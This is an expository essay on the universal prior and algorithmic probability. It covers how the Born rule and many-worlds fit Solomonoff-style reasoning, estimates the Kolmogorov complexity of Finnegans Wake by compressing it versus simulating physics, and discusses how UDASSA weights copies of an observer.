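The sizes of the amplitudes here are in a ratio of 3 to 1, and the Born rule squares them. Raising them to a different power gives labels of different lengths.

| Weight of a branch | Probabilities of the two outcomes | Bits to locate the record |
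|---|---|---|
| The same for every branch | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100 |
| Size of the amplitude | 0.75 and 0.25 | 57 |
| Size squared (Born rule) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 47 |
| Size cubed | 0.964 and 0.036 | 53 |

The 53-bit advantage over equal labels is a factor of about 10^16. Even if the instruction to square the amplitudes took 30 bits, these measurements would still favour the Born rule, and the advantage grows with every further measurement. One observed history can therefore be strong evidence for the Born rule even if all the other histories exist. A collapse theory with Born probabilities also needs 47 bits, so the history is not evidence for many-worlds over collapse.

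An observer who sees 27 or more rare results would reach a different conclusion, because equal labels are then shorter than Born-weighted ones. More than 99.9999% of the 2^100 branches contain at least 27 rare results, so if we simply count branches, almost all of them hold an observer whose record counts against the Born rule. By Born weight, those branches make up only about a millionth of the total. An observer with a 90 to 10 record has good reason to use the Born rule, but she can say that most observers are in her position only if she already weights them by that rule.

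### Christiano's rule for selecting an experience

The computer scientist Paul Christiano put this reasoning in terms of UDASSA in a LessWrong post in April 2011. On his view, a program that describes someone's experience needs a way to extract an observer from the quantum state as well as a description of the universe. Christiano compares two ways. One computes the state at some time and draws a classical configuration, an arrangement in which everything has a definite position, with probability proportional to its squared amplitude. The other uses the amplitude without squaring it. Either can produce any experience if it gets the right random bits, so the relevant difference is the share of random inputs that leads to experiences like ours. Christiano says that under the squared rule nearly all observers would see, for example, the stars behave as we see them behave, while under the other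 rule almost none would.

He also considers a hybrid that uses plain amplitudes to find a physicist about to run an experiment and squared amplitudes to pick the result. He rejects it as too complex, for the same reason that Solomonoff induction gives little weight to laws that change for one experiment.

Squaring is also more natural mathematically. If a configuration with amplitude 1 evolves into two with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the squares add up to 1 (0.36 + 0.64), while the amplitudes add up to 1.4. The Schrödinger equation always preserves the sum of the squares, so a program can use the squares as probabilities without rescaling them. A program that used plain amplitudes would have to rescale them at every moment, and Christiano says that their sum is infinite in an infinite universe, so rescaling would be impossible there.

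These are reasons to think that the squared rule is short, but they don't derive it from the rest of quantum theory. Readers of the post complained about this, and Christiano acknowledged it himself. He treats the selection rule as one of the laws of physics and expects it to hold tomorrow because it has held so far. If another sampling rule describes our experience better than the universal distribution does, the likelihood ratio between them has a bound that depends only on how complicated the other rule is, according to the LessWrong wiki page *UDASSA*.

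Treating the Born rule as a law weakens the case that many-worlds is simpler, because the many-worlds program then contains a rule for sampling outcomes, just as a collapse program does. A proof like Sebens and Carroll's, that a rational observer should use squared amplitudes, would justify this rule but wouldn't remove it from the program. Removing it would require a physical account in which counting branches alone produced the right frequencies. The economist Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which large branches destroy the records in small ones, is an attempt at such an account.

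Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, reviews Hanson's proposal and other attempts to derive the Born rule from many-worlds, and judges them unsuccessful or only partly successful. He offers no new proof because he thinks the mathematician Andrew Gleason's theorem is about as close to one as anybody should expect. Gleason assumed that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on which other outcomes the measurement distinguishes, a condition called noncontextuality. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only the Born rule satisfies it. Branch counting violates it, as the example of Alice's two devices showed. Randall argues that the assumption is harmless if we interpret probability by counting the programs that generate an observer. He also suggests that a complete proof may have to derive the other postulates of quantum theory at the same time.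 Even if he is right, the case against branch counting depends on noncontextuality, so a defender of branch counting will want an independent argument for that assumption.

### From a quantum state to a stream of observations

Some participants also objected that the quantum state, the Born rule and the observer's address aren't enough to produce her data. The Born rule gives the probabilities of the answers to a question, so the program must also specify the question. If a particle's spin is definitely up, asking "up or down?" gives "up" with certainty, while asking "left or right?" gives each answer half the time. In a laboratory, the apparatus determines the question. A program that starts from the state of the whole universe needs an instruction to do this, and physicists haven't agreed on one. Page (2009) argued in *The Born Rule Dies* that the rule works only if the observer can distinguish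 all the possible outcomes, so copies of her make the problem worse.

The program must also connect one moment to the next. Christiano's rule draws a configuration at a single time, which suits UDASSA's separate moments but not the growing string of Solomonoff induction. Suppose a particle's spin has equal amplitudes for up and down, and a physicist measures it twice in the same direction. Quantum theory predicts the same result both times. A program that drew a new configuration after each measurement and printed the latest result would print two different results half the time.

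One way to fix this is to keep only the part of the state that agrees with each result, as a collapse theory does. Another is to draw once, at the end, and read the whole record from the observer's memory. The two methods could give different predictions in experiments that erase memories, although those experiments would be hard to carry out. Those who raised the problem didn't think it was insoluble. But any solution adds instructions to the program, and if it discards the branches that disagree with each result, the many-worlds program does much of what a collapse program does.

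### A million fair flips

Two LessWrong posts from 2011 argued that the universal prior should have difficulty with random data. *Born rule or universal prior?* imagined flipping a quantum coin a million times and estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of the result. By the Born rule, the answer is about a million bits, because few strings have a much shorter program. The universal prior favours strings with short programs, so it seems to imply an answer well below a million.

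*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* sharpened the objection. Suppose an observer has seen a million flips and found no pattern. The Born rule gives every sequence of 1,000 further flips a probability of 2^−1000. But any program that fits the data must already contain the first million results, so continuing with 1,000 heads seems to take only a few more bits, while continuing with a patternless sequence takes 1,000 more. The universal prior should then strongly favour the heads. The post concluded that experiments should show this difference but have not, and that this "seems to dash hopes" for theories like UDASSA.

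To see how much of this is right, call the number of flips so far n and compare two programs. One copies its random input to the output forever, like the copying program in the toy example. The other copies its input until step n and then prints heads forever. Both have to read the n bits that the observer has seen, so those bits cancel. But the second program must also contain the number n, or it wouldn't know when to switch. The switch therefore costs about K(n) bits, plus a constant c for the extra instructions. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove a general theorem that implies

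M(1,000 heads, given the first n flips) ≥ 2^−(K(n) + c).

A typical number near a million takes 20 bits to write and several more to mark where it ends. If K(n) + c is 30, 1,000 heads has a probability of at least 2^−30, or about one in a billion. That is roughly 10^292 times the probability the Born rule gives it, so the post is right that the universal prior strongly favours 1,000 heads over any particular patternless sequence.

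The observer still shouldn't expect heads. In this comparison, the program that switches has a billionth of the weight of the program that goes on copying. One thousand heads is far more probable than any other single sequence, but there are 2^1000 sequences, and almost all of them look random. The same is true in UDASSA, where a moment in which someone remembers the million flips and then 1,000 heads has about 2^970 times the measure of a moment with one particular patternless ending. But there are almost 2^1000 patternless moments, so together they have about a billion times the measure of the moment with heads. Christiano had made a similar point to a reader who asked why we don't see ten heads in a row more often than HTTTTHTHTT. He replied that after an observer has seen a process behave randomly, a switch to a simple law is as unlikely as any other arbitrary change in the laws of physics.

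If 30 heads did follow the million mixed flips, the two programs would be about equally probable, and after 40 the switch would be a thousand times more probable. That seems reasonable, since anyone who saw 40 heads in a row from a quantum device would suspect it had broken.

### When a switch is least unlikely

Using K(n) has the odd consequence that the universal prior gives more probability to a change after exactly a million flips than after 1,362,907, because a million is easier to describe. *Born rule or universal prior?* extended this point to 3↑↑↑↑3, a number far too large to write out in digits but describable in a few symbols. Should someone who has seen that many fair flips expect the Born rule to fail next, merely because the number has a short description?

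Hutter found the same effect in data without noise. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he shows that after a long run of identical observations, such as black ravens or sunrises, the probability of an exception at step n is still at least a constant times 2^−K(n). This probability doesn't shrink steadily, because numbers with short descriptions keep turning up, though they become very rare. The values of 2^−K(n) over all n sum to at most one, so no more than 1,024 numbers can have a K(n) of 10 bits or less. The total probability of an exception, summed over all future steps, is also finite.

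This protection depends on the program having to specify n. One commenter noted that if a hypothesis could refer directly to the observer's present moment, "random until now, then heads" would take only a constant number of bits to specify at any time. Programs on a monotone machine can't refer to the present moment, so they have to count the steps.

### The bound on total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the combined error of all M's predictions is limited. The proof, as Chernov and colleagues present it, starts from dominance. Let μ be the true distribution, which here is the fair coin, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest description. For every record x, however long, dominance implies that

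ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its flips. The logarithm on the left is therefore a sum with one term per flip, which compares the probability that μ gave to the result with the probability that M gave to it. Now average over all possible records, weighting each by its probability under μ. The average of each term is the relative entropy between the two predictions. This quantity is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities for heads and for tails. If m and p are the probabilities of heads according to M and μ on a given flip, and m′ and p′ are the probabilities of tails, then

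expected total of (m − p)² + (m′ − p′)² over all flips ≤ K(μ) × ln 2.

The total covers infinitely many flips, but the right-hand side is fixed. In the toy example, the fair coin took three bits to describe, so the right-hand side is about 2.1. Each flip on which M's probabilities are wrong by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such flips is at most 104. For errors of 0.01, it is at most about 10,400.

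This answers *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, which acknowledged that M's probability for a record can't fall below the Born probability by more than a constant factor, but argued that experiments should detect that factor. The factor applies once to the whole record, not to each flip. If M gives a million-flip record one-eighth of its Born probability, the average discrepancy is about two parts in a million per flip. The observer in the post asked about 1,000 flips at once, which the guarantee also covers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that convergence to the true distribution also holds for predictions many steps ahead, and even for the whole infinite future.

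The bound can be very loose. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one patternless 512 by 512 pixel colour image. The standard bound allows over six million errors, though any sensible method would predict the image after seeing it once or twice. They therefore bound future errors using the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus K(n). For someone whose past data already contain the laws of physics, the remaining error is closer to the few dozen bits of K(n) than to the thousands of bits in the laws.

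### Dai's correction

*Born rule or universal prior?* was followed some years later by a new version of the question from the same author. Perhaps M learns to predict the next ten flips but still assigns high probability to the next million having a short description. One could then flip a coin, search for short programs that reproduce the results, and count a failure to find any as evidence against the universal prior.

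Dai first cited a theorem about predictions after a long record, then realised that its guarantee after a million flips was no better than at the start. His successful reply was to ask what the failed search should make us believe instead. Presumably, it should make us more confident that every sequence is equally likely. But then we must have given that hypothesis some probability before the search, so our real prior was a mixture of the universal prior and the fair coin. Such a mixture is itself a universal prior, so the failed search only shifts weight towards a hypothesis that was already in the prior. For example, if M gives the fair coin a weight of one-eighth, an equal mixture of M and the fair coin gives it a weight of nine-sixteenths and still includes every other hypothesis.

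The author accepted this and identified his mistake. He had pictured the universal prior as a mixture of programs that each print one infinite sequence. No such program represents a fair coin. M also includes finite programs whose outputs are only the beginnings of sequences, and these together supply the coin's probabilities, as the inputs to the copying program do in the toy example.

### Records that the bound leaves out

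The error bound is an average over records, weighted by μ. In a many-worlds setting, μ is the Born rule, so errors are small in all branches except a set with little total Born weight. The bound gives no reason to weight branches this way. Every record occurs in some branch, including a million heads in a row, and an observer with that record would expect another head with near certainty even though the amplitudes for heads and tails are still equal. Chernov and colleagues point out that M can predict badly after an untypical past. So the bound shows how someone could learn the Born rule from a typical record, but the definition of a typical record already relies on that rule.

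A small gap remains because a universal prior can predict poorly even on a record that passes every test of randomness. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ if the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some fixed limit as the record x grows. Roughly, no program finds more than a fixed number of bits' worth of pattern beyond what μ predicts. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, describes a universal prior that fails to predict well on one of these random sequences. He avoids this by predicting with the single computable distribution that best explains the data so far, which keeps the total squared error finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

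Other authors use the same notion of randomness to state a law about one history, without averaging over many. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, apply it to Bohmian mechanics, a single-history theory in which the wave function guides particles that always have definite positions. The theory needs a postulate about how the initial positions are distributed, but it is unclear what such a distribution means for a universe that begins only once. They replace this postulate with a law that the initial state is Martin-Löf random. In their toy model, the law guarantees the Born rule's statistics for every experimental procedure that a computer could specify. *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics* (2025) restates the Born rule as the claim that repeated measurements produce a Martin-Löf random sequence, and derives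 it from a postulate, the principle of typicality.

A law of this kind doesn't have to name the history, and it excludes an endless run of heads instead of just making it improbable. But Martin-Löf randomness is a property of infinite sequences, and putting a million heads in front of a random sequence leaves it random. The law therefore excludes no finite record. An observer who has seen 90 common results and 10 rare ones still needs probabilities, or lengths in bits, to decide what her record supports.

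## 2011 onwards: how probable is a given text?

A book is easier to measure than an observer's whole record, which nobody can write out. In 2011, a LessWrong contributor asked whether the Kolmogorov complexity of *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's last novel, was closer to 10% of the text's length or to 0.1%. Compression programs shorten a text by exploiting its patterns. But the laws of physics seem to be simple, and they produced the book, so a program that simulates the universe and then locates the book in it might be far shorter than any compressed file.

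### Compressing the book directly

The Oxford Text Archive's electronic edition of *Finnegans Wake* (1992) is a plain-text file of about 1.33 million characters, or 10.6 million bits at eight bits per character.

Hutter runs a contest for compressing the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a winning entry from September 2024 that takes 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. At that rate, the *Wake* would take about 1.2 million bits, or 11% of its uncompressed size.

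The contest counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file. Otherwise an entrant could store the text in the decompressor, which, as the essay *Hutter Prize* points out, only moves the information from one place to the other. The rule excludes large language models, which predict English very well, because they are too big. The smallest models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) have about a billion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, such a model would be nearly a hundred times the size of the uncompressed *Wake*.

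A decompressor also adds proportionally more to the compressed size of one novel than to that of a gigabyte of text. The decompressor that won a smaller version of the contest in 2017 takes 42,448 bytes, or 340,000 bits. Joyce's prose is also unusually hard to predict. *How unreadable are James Joyce's novels*, an article in the magazine Significance, counts 57,637 different words among the 228,626 in *Finnegans Wake*, while the longer *Ulysses* has 30,148. One LessWrong reader ran Joyce's books through the compressor paq8l, which reduced *Dubliners* to 24 bytes per 100 characters and *Finnegans Wake* to 33, or 3.5 million bits for the whole book. The estimate of 1.2 million bits therefore favours direct compression, which makes it harder for a simulation to beat.

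### Simulating the universe and pointing

The observable universe is about 5 × 10^61 Planck lengths across and 8 × 10^60 Planck times old. Current physics stops being reliable at the scale of these tiny units. Specifying a position to the nearest Planck length takes about 205 bits for each of three dimensions, and a time takes another 202, so a complete coordinate takes about 820 bits. Adding Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for the laws of physics gives a program of about 17,000 bits, which is 0.16% of the uncompressed file and about one-seventieth of the compressed one.

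These figures depend on the assumption that the laws and a short description of the beginning determine a single history. That would be true in Schmidhuber's universe, where a short program generates all the apparent noise.

Someone objected that the program would also have to recognise the right book, because many things in the universe might have the title *Finnegans Wake*. A program with a coordinate doesn't have to recognise anything, because it just reads what is at that place. But it does need rules for turning matter into characters. For a printed copy, these would have to cover ink, letter shapes and the order of pages. A copy of the Oxford file on a disk is easier to read, since the disk stores each bit as a small region in one of two states. The program then needs only a starting point, the layout of the disk and a test that distinguishes the two states. Even if these instructions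 took 100,000 bits, the total would be a tenth the size of the compressed file.

The copy must also match the required text exactly. Joan and Donald Theall, who edited the file that Oxford distributes, worked from a scan of the 1950 edition and incorporated its errata, so their text differs from many printed copies. A program that reads a faulty copy can include a list of corrections, each taking about 20 bits for the position and 7 for the character, so a thousand misprints would add about 27,000 bits. Finding and reading the right text therefore lengthens the program but does not remove its advantage.

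Corrections are efficient only when there are few of them. Another LessWrong suggestion was to reconstruct the novel from a plot summary, a knowledge of English and a description of Joyce's style, and then correct the mistakes. At 27 bits each, one correction in every 30 characters would take 0.9 bits per character, slightly more than the 0.89 that direct compression needs. The reconstruction would therefore have to get more than 29 out of 30 characters right, and no plot summary makes that possible.

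### What branching adds

If quantum events are truly random, the laws don't determine a single history. Chance affected the mutations that led to humans, how English developed, and probably many of Joyce's word choices. The program must somehow specify how these events turned out.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the relevant formula. For any computable probability distribution f over texts,

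K(x) ≤ K(f) + log2(1/f(x)) + a constant.

Here, f(x) is the total Born weight of the branches in which the text x appears at the chosen place and time. K(f) covers the laws, the coordinate and the instructions for reading. The second term is the length of a label that picks out x, and more probable texts get shorter labels, as with the Born-weighted labels for measurement records.

Nobody can calculate the probability that physics gives to the *Wake*, but experiments with human readers give some idea of how much freedom a writer has. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, reports tests at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued. Their guesses implied an upper limit of 0.9 to 1.4 bits of information per character, for someone who already knows the language and style. (One experimenter's estimates were so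 low that less successful guessers suggested telepathic contact with the authors.)

If physics left 0.89 bits of uncertainty in each character of the *Wake*, the label would take 1.2 million bits, and the simulation would save nothing. At half a bit per character, the label would take about 660,000 bits, and the whole program would be a little over half as long as the compressed file. For the label to be only 0.1% as long as the file, the uncertainty would have to be less than one bit per 100 characters. Almost every word of the novel would then have been inevitable, which is hard to believe because so many of the words are invented.

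A counting argument shows that the label is unlikely to be much longer than the compressed file, even though it has to account for the evolution of humans, the English language and Joyce's parents. Just as few histories have programs much shorter than themselves, the chance of compressing a series of fair coin flips by more than k bits is below 2^−k, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains. A similar result holds for unequal probabilities. If a text comes from the distribution f, the chance that a given compression method produces a file more than k bits shorter than the text's label is at most 2^−k. Because we chose the place knowing there was a book there, we also have to allow for 2^820 possible places, which adds 820 bits to the margin. Apart from the instructions for reading, the simulation should therefore be at most about 18,000 bits longer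 than the best compressed file. The margin has to be wider if life is so rare that a typical universe of this size contains no books.

The label can be this short because it specifies only the events that affect the text. It has to select English from all the languages that might have evolved, but a compressor also uses bits to make that choice when it includes English words and spelling.

Some readers on LessWrong concluded that simulating physics would make the program longer. They may be right for one novel, but the difference would be small. For a large library, the simulation could make the program shorter, because the laws and the reading instructions are stated only once. If these fixed parts take 118,000 bits, and the simulation saves a tenth of a bit per character compared with the compressor, the savings would equal the fixed parts after about 1.2 million characters, slightly less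 than the length of the *Wake*.

We don't know whether physics would have such an advantage over the best compressor. Scheibner and colleagues find that language models predict web pages and Wikipedia better as they see more of the preceding text, with no clear limit even at 10,000 characters. English therefore contains long-range patterns that a compressor could still exploit. But poems are harder to predict, and their predictability seems to reach a limit. The *Wake* is probably more like a poem than an encyclopaedia.

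Branching also affects Finney's guess that the shortest way to produce an experience is to compute a universe and locate the observer in it. His two-part program needs a label for the chance events that shaped the experience, including its memories. If the experience is typical of what physics produces, the counting argument implies that no rival program is much shorter. But the two-part program may be only slightly shorter than its best rival, so a few thousand bits in the code that reads a brain could determine which is shorter.

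### Adding up the branches

M(text) adds up the contributions from every branch that contains the text, so no single branch has to be chosen. Suppose that physics produces 2^30 equally weighted branches, and that 2^20 of them contain the *Wake* at the chosen place but can differ in everything else. A program that prints the text from a particular branch needs a 30-bit label for that branch, so its weight is 2^−30 times the weight of the laws and the coordinate. There are 2^20 such programs, and together they contribute 2^−10 times that weight to M(text).

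A deterministic program that prints the *Wake* still needs a locator to specify which text to print, but the locator can pick out the text directly. The program can compute all the branches, add up the weight of each text and use a code in which the *Wake* has a 10-bit label. Computing all the branches takes extremely long, but running time doesn't affect a program's length.

In general, a text with many long programs whose total weight is large must also have a short program, as the correction to Soares's argument implied. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) credits this result to Levin. So the *Wake* can have a high probability without anyone naming a branch, but any program that is certain to print it must contain about as many bits as that probability implies.

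The same summing means that the 820-bit coordinate is more precise than it needs to be. If any starting point within a tenth of a millimetre and any moment within the same day would do, specifying the position and time takes only about 350 bits. This is because 2^470 Planck-scale coordinates work equally well and their weights add up, as do the weights of equally good choices of origin and axes in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*.

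### Can one novel locate another?

The LessWrong discussion then turned to whether a program that already had *Finnegans Wake* could print *War and Peace* from only a couple of kilobytes of further instructions. If *Finnegans Wake* occurs only in certain branches, the program might be able to use it to find our branch, which also contains *War and Peace*.

In the paper that introduced his measure of information, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov asked what it could mean to measure the information in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* by probability, when nobody knows the set of possible novels or how probable each one is. His measure, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text, doesn't require those probabilities. The length depends on the choice of machine, but he expected the lengths for reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and hundreds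 of bits hardly matter for a whole novel.

He also defined the complexity of one text relative to another. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it can read x. The information that x conveys about y is then

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x),

which is the number of bits that having x saves.

Kolmogorov, for example, takes a table of random digits and makes a new table from the last digit of each one's square. A 7 becomes 9, because 7 × 7 is 49. A 3 also becomes 9, so a 9 in the new table could stand for 3 or 7. A random digit contains about 3.3 bits of information. Knowing the last digit of its square leaves an average of 0.8 bits to find, so the new table conveys about 2.5 bits per digit about the old one.

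Kolmogorov and Levin later proved that this information is nearly the same in both directions. If K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both texts, then, up to a small error,

I(x:y) ≈ I(y:x) ≈ K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

The quantity on the right is the saving from describing the two texts together. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the mutual information and interprets it as the number of bits their descriptions can share. The error grows with the logarithm of the complexities, so for million-bit texts it is only tens of bits. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) shows why the equality isn't exact. A patternless string determines its own length, but in Kolmogorov's original version of the measure, knowing the length saves almost nothing when describing the string.

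Suppose the *Wake* takes 1.2 million bits, an English translation of *War and Peace* takes 2.5 million, and the two together take 3.5 million. They share 200,000 bits, so someone who has the *Wake* needs 2.3 million more to produce *War and Peace*. A program that prints both books needs only one English dictionary, which is an obvious source of such savings.

Simulating physics could reveal less obvious connections. The program could keep only the branches that contain the *Wake* and look for *War and Peace* in those. Most of these branches probably have an Earth, a Europe and a Napoleon, who appears in both novels. If *War and Peace* is 2^200,000 times as probable in these branches as in branches generally, its label becomes 200,000 bits shorter. Bennett describes the physical basis for this. In a world that has not settled into equilibrium, distant objects can be correlated because they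 share a history.

But the *Wake* can't shorten *War and Peace* to a couple of kilobytes (about 16,000 bits). It would have to supply nearly 2.5 million bits of information, and it contains only 1.2 million. These estimates are rough, but *War and Peace* is more than twice as long as the *Wake*, so the conclusion holds unless Tolstoy's prose has less than half as much information per character as Joyce's. The *Wake* also can't identify our exact branch, because the history of the world involved far more than 1.2 million bits of chance. Simulating more physics doesn't help, since processing a text with a short program can't add much to the information it has about another text.

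*Information Distance* (2010) distinguishes mutual information from common information, a third string, such as a dictionary, that is easy to compute from either text alone. Two texts can have a lot of mutual information and very little common information. Even if the two novels share 200,000 bits because of European history, a program may not be able to extract the same 200,000-bit account of that history from each.

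### Accidental copies

A program could also search for the book instead of using a coordinate. It could scan the universe for the opening words of the *Wake*, "riverrun, past Eve and Adam's", and print the next 1.3 million characters. Those 29 characters take up 232 bits. If the program reads a random string at each of 2^820 places, the opening occurs by accident about 2^588 times, almost always followed by gibberish. In a single history, a quotation of about a hundred characters would exclude most of these accidents. But a search across all branches eventually finds every possible continuation of any quotation. To be sure of finding the *Wake* first, the program would need a test containing about as much information as the whole book.

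The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose wider criticism of UDASSA concerns copies of observers, gives an example similar to the *Hamlet* on an altar in the Library of Babel. A copy of the play stands on a big pedestal, next to a library of all possible books of some length greater than the play's. A program that searches the library for the first book with *Hamlet*'s opening line will probably find one that turns into nonsense. A program that searches for the complete play must already contain it, and will find a copy that nobody wrote. The program "print the book on the pedestal" avoids both problems.

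Suppose this instruction takes 50 bits and a shelf number in the library takes 200,000. The pedestal copy then has 2^199,950 times the weight of a library copy. This weighting affects the prediction of what comes after the last line. In the pedestal copy, the back cover comes next. The library's books are longer than *Hamlet*, so random letters usually follow the play there. The universal prior strongly favours the back cover, even though the library has far more copies of the play.

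A true history can lose this kind of advantage if it goes on long enough. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a row of cells that change according to a fixed deterministic rule, starting in a simple state and developing complicated structures. For a while, the shortest program for the current state retraces the history from the starting state, the rule and the number of steps. But suppose the system settles into equilibrium and continues for a time that grows exponentially with its size. Specifying the exact number of steps then takes about as many bits as the state itself contains, so the true history is no more plausible than a program that stores the state and prints it.

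The actual *Wake* doesn't have this problem, because a date in our universe takes only about 202 bits. A copy that arose by chance long after the universe had reached equilibrium would need a date about as long as the uncompressed file, because chance produces gibberish as readily as English. Bennett says the inhabitants of any universe that will eventually reach equilibrium have to assume, without observational evidence, that they live unusually early in its history. The universal prior includes a form of this assumption, because early dates generally take fewer bits to write.

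## 2011 to 2021: how copies of an observer share the weight

The copy of *Hamlet* on the pedestal outweighs the copies in the library because it is much easier to find. Copies of a person, such as identical brains on similar planets, might all be about equally easy to find. On the universal prior, how likely an observer is to be each copy depends on the lengths of the locators, and so does whether the number of copies is a reason to believe in the universe that contains them.

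In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (April 2011), Christiano proposed applying the universal prior directly to experiences. He seems to have reinvented UDASSA. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Christiano added a note crediting Dai after Dai replied to the post.

### A universe and a place in it

The usual approach is to choose a universe by its simplicity and then apply a separate rule, such as SSA or SIA, to the observers in it. Christiano needs only one rule. Like Finney, he expects the shortest description of a person's experience to have two parts, which he writes as a pair (U, x), where U describes the universe and x is the locator.

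Suppose U takes 1,000 bits and the locator x takes 300. One copy of the person then has a weight of 2^−1300. A second copy with an equally long locator doubles the total to 2^−1299, the same as a single copy with a locator one bit shorter. Hutter's rule selects only the shortest pair, so the second copy would not count, whereas Christiano adds the weights of the pairs.

As in Finney's version, the total stays finite even in an infinite universe, because copies that are harder to locate get less weight.

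One reader objected that this amounts to solipsism. A universe plus a locator is one way to describe an experience, so the shortest description can't be longer than that, and it needn't mention a universe. Christiano accepted that his approach starts from a single mind, but he thinks the shortest description of that mind specifies the universe and then locates the mind within it. The reader then asked whether all of quantum mechanics and general relativity is implicit in Socrates' state of mind, since a smaller, cruder world might produce the same thoughts from a shorter program. The estimates for *Finnegans Wake* lend this some support, because the description through physics was at best moderately shorter than direct compression, and Socrates' memories contain few traces of modern physics.

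### Splitting a computer in two

Christiano's test case is a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you. Someone can split it down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, and both will keep running the simulation. Does the thick computer count for as much as the two thin ones together?

If it counts for less, then dividing it creates more of your experience, and we need to know exactly when that happens. The two layers might have been able to run independently while they were still touching. Or two separate computers might compare their states at regular intervals and destroy themselves if they ever differ, and it is then unclear whether there are two copies or one. Christiano found no way to settle such cases without extremely counterintuitive results.

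He therefore accepts that the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one. Two locators of equal length lead to the simulation on the thick computer, one through each layer. After the computer is divided, each locator leads to one of the two thin computers, so the total weight stays the same.

Dai tested this by imagining that you learn you live on a thick computer, and its owner offers either to move you to a thin one or to toss a coin and shut you down if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so on Christiano's view you should be indifferent. Yet you wouldn't notice the move, while the coin toss might end your life. Another reader objected that two nearly identical descriptions shouldn't count for as much as two very different ones, since most people would prefer a world of many different people to one person on a thick computer.

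AgentME, a LessWrong commenter, challenged the calculation. Christiano treats the locator as a coordinate, but it could be a program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it. Suppose a thick computer will lose one of its layers if a coin lands heads. If locators are coordinates, half of them stop working after heads, so the simulated person should expect tails with odds of 2 to 1. A tracking program can follow the computer with almost the same instructions whether or not it gets thinner, so the person's weight stays nearly the same and the odds stay close to even.

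A real split is different, because a tracking program that reaches two working computers needs an extra bit to specify which one to follow. The halves share the original weight, as they do for Christiano, but the thickness of the wires no longer matters. This also removes Dai's problem, since moving to a thin computer would barely reduce an observer's weight.

Tracking programs and coordinates also give different weights when copying is repeated. In another of Dai's examples, you are copied at time 0, and the copy is copied again at time 1, so there are three of you at time 2. If all three have coordinates of the same length, each gets a third of the weight. A program that has followed you since before time 0 needs one bit to stay with the original and two bits to reach either of the others, so the shares are one-half, one-quarter and one-quarter. Dai complained that UDASSA doesn't determine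 which set of shares you should expect, because it gives weights to separate moments without linking them into lives. A tracking program would provide such links, but nobody has shown that the shortest locator is a tracking program.

### A trillion copies

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher uses SIA, so he considers a universe with a trillion times as many copies of him to be a trillion times as probable. In a LessWrong dialogue by Charlie Steiner, an engineer who uses Solomonoff induction disagrees. The engineer thinks "the universe is large and I am copy number 10 billion" is less probable than "the universe is large and I am copy number 1", because the larger number takes more bits to write.

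Writing the number n takes about log2 n bits, so copy n has 1/n of the weight of copy 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... over a trillion terms is about 28. A universe with a trillion copies is therefore about 28 times as probable as a universe with one, if their laws are equally simple. But by the same method, a universe with ten trillion copies is only about 10 times as probable as one with ten, and one with a trillion trillion is only about twice as probable as one with a trillion. Steiner found it strange that the ratio should change when both populations grow by the same proportion.

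Readers of the dialogue found a mistake in the coding. If a machine reads a number one digit at a time, the code must also mark where the number ends, which takes more bits. In one standard code, copy 1 gets a weight of 1/2, copies 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and the next four get 1/32 each. These weights never add up to more than one, however many copies there are. Weights of 1/n have no such limit on their sum, so they can't form a probability distribution over an unlimited population.

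Other readers thought that numbering the copies in this way was a mistake, because the order is arbitrary. If a program has to single out one of a trillion copies and treats them all alike, each copy needs a 40-bit number and so gets about a trillionth of the weight. Together, the copies have about the same weight as a single copy that needs no number.

| Locator | Total for one copy | Total for a trillion copies | Ratio |
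|---|---|---|---|
| An address of 100 bits in either universe | 2^−100 | 10^12 × 2^−100 | 1 trillion |
| The number n in log2 n bits | 1 | 28 | 28 |
| The number n with its end marked | 1/2 | Almost 1 | 2 |
| A number just long enough to distinguish the copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the universal prior sometimes supports the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. It does if the address is equally long in both universes, which depends on why one universe has more copies. If a locator gives a position in space, doubling a universe's length, width and height adds three bits to the address and makes room for eight times as many copies, so the total weight doesn't change. A universe that has a trillion times as many copies because it is a trillion times larger therefore gets no extra weight. If it is instead the same size but a trillion times more crowded, the address stays the same length and the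 total weight is a trillion times greater. For this kind of locator, the total weight depends on the density of copies, meaning the fraction of places that contain one.

Astronomers can sometimes check the density of copies of us more easily than their number. One participant remarked that two theories that fit our surroundings can't differ much in the density they predict, because we would see any copies that were close enough.

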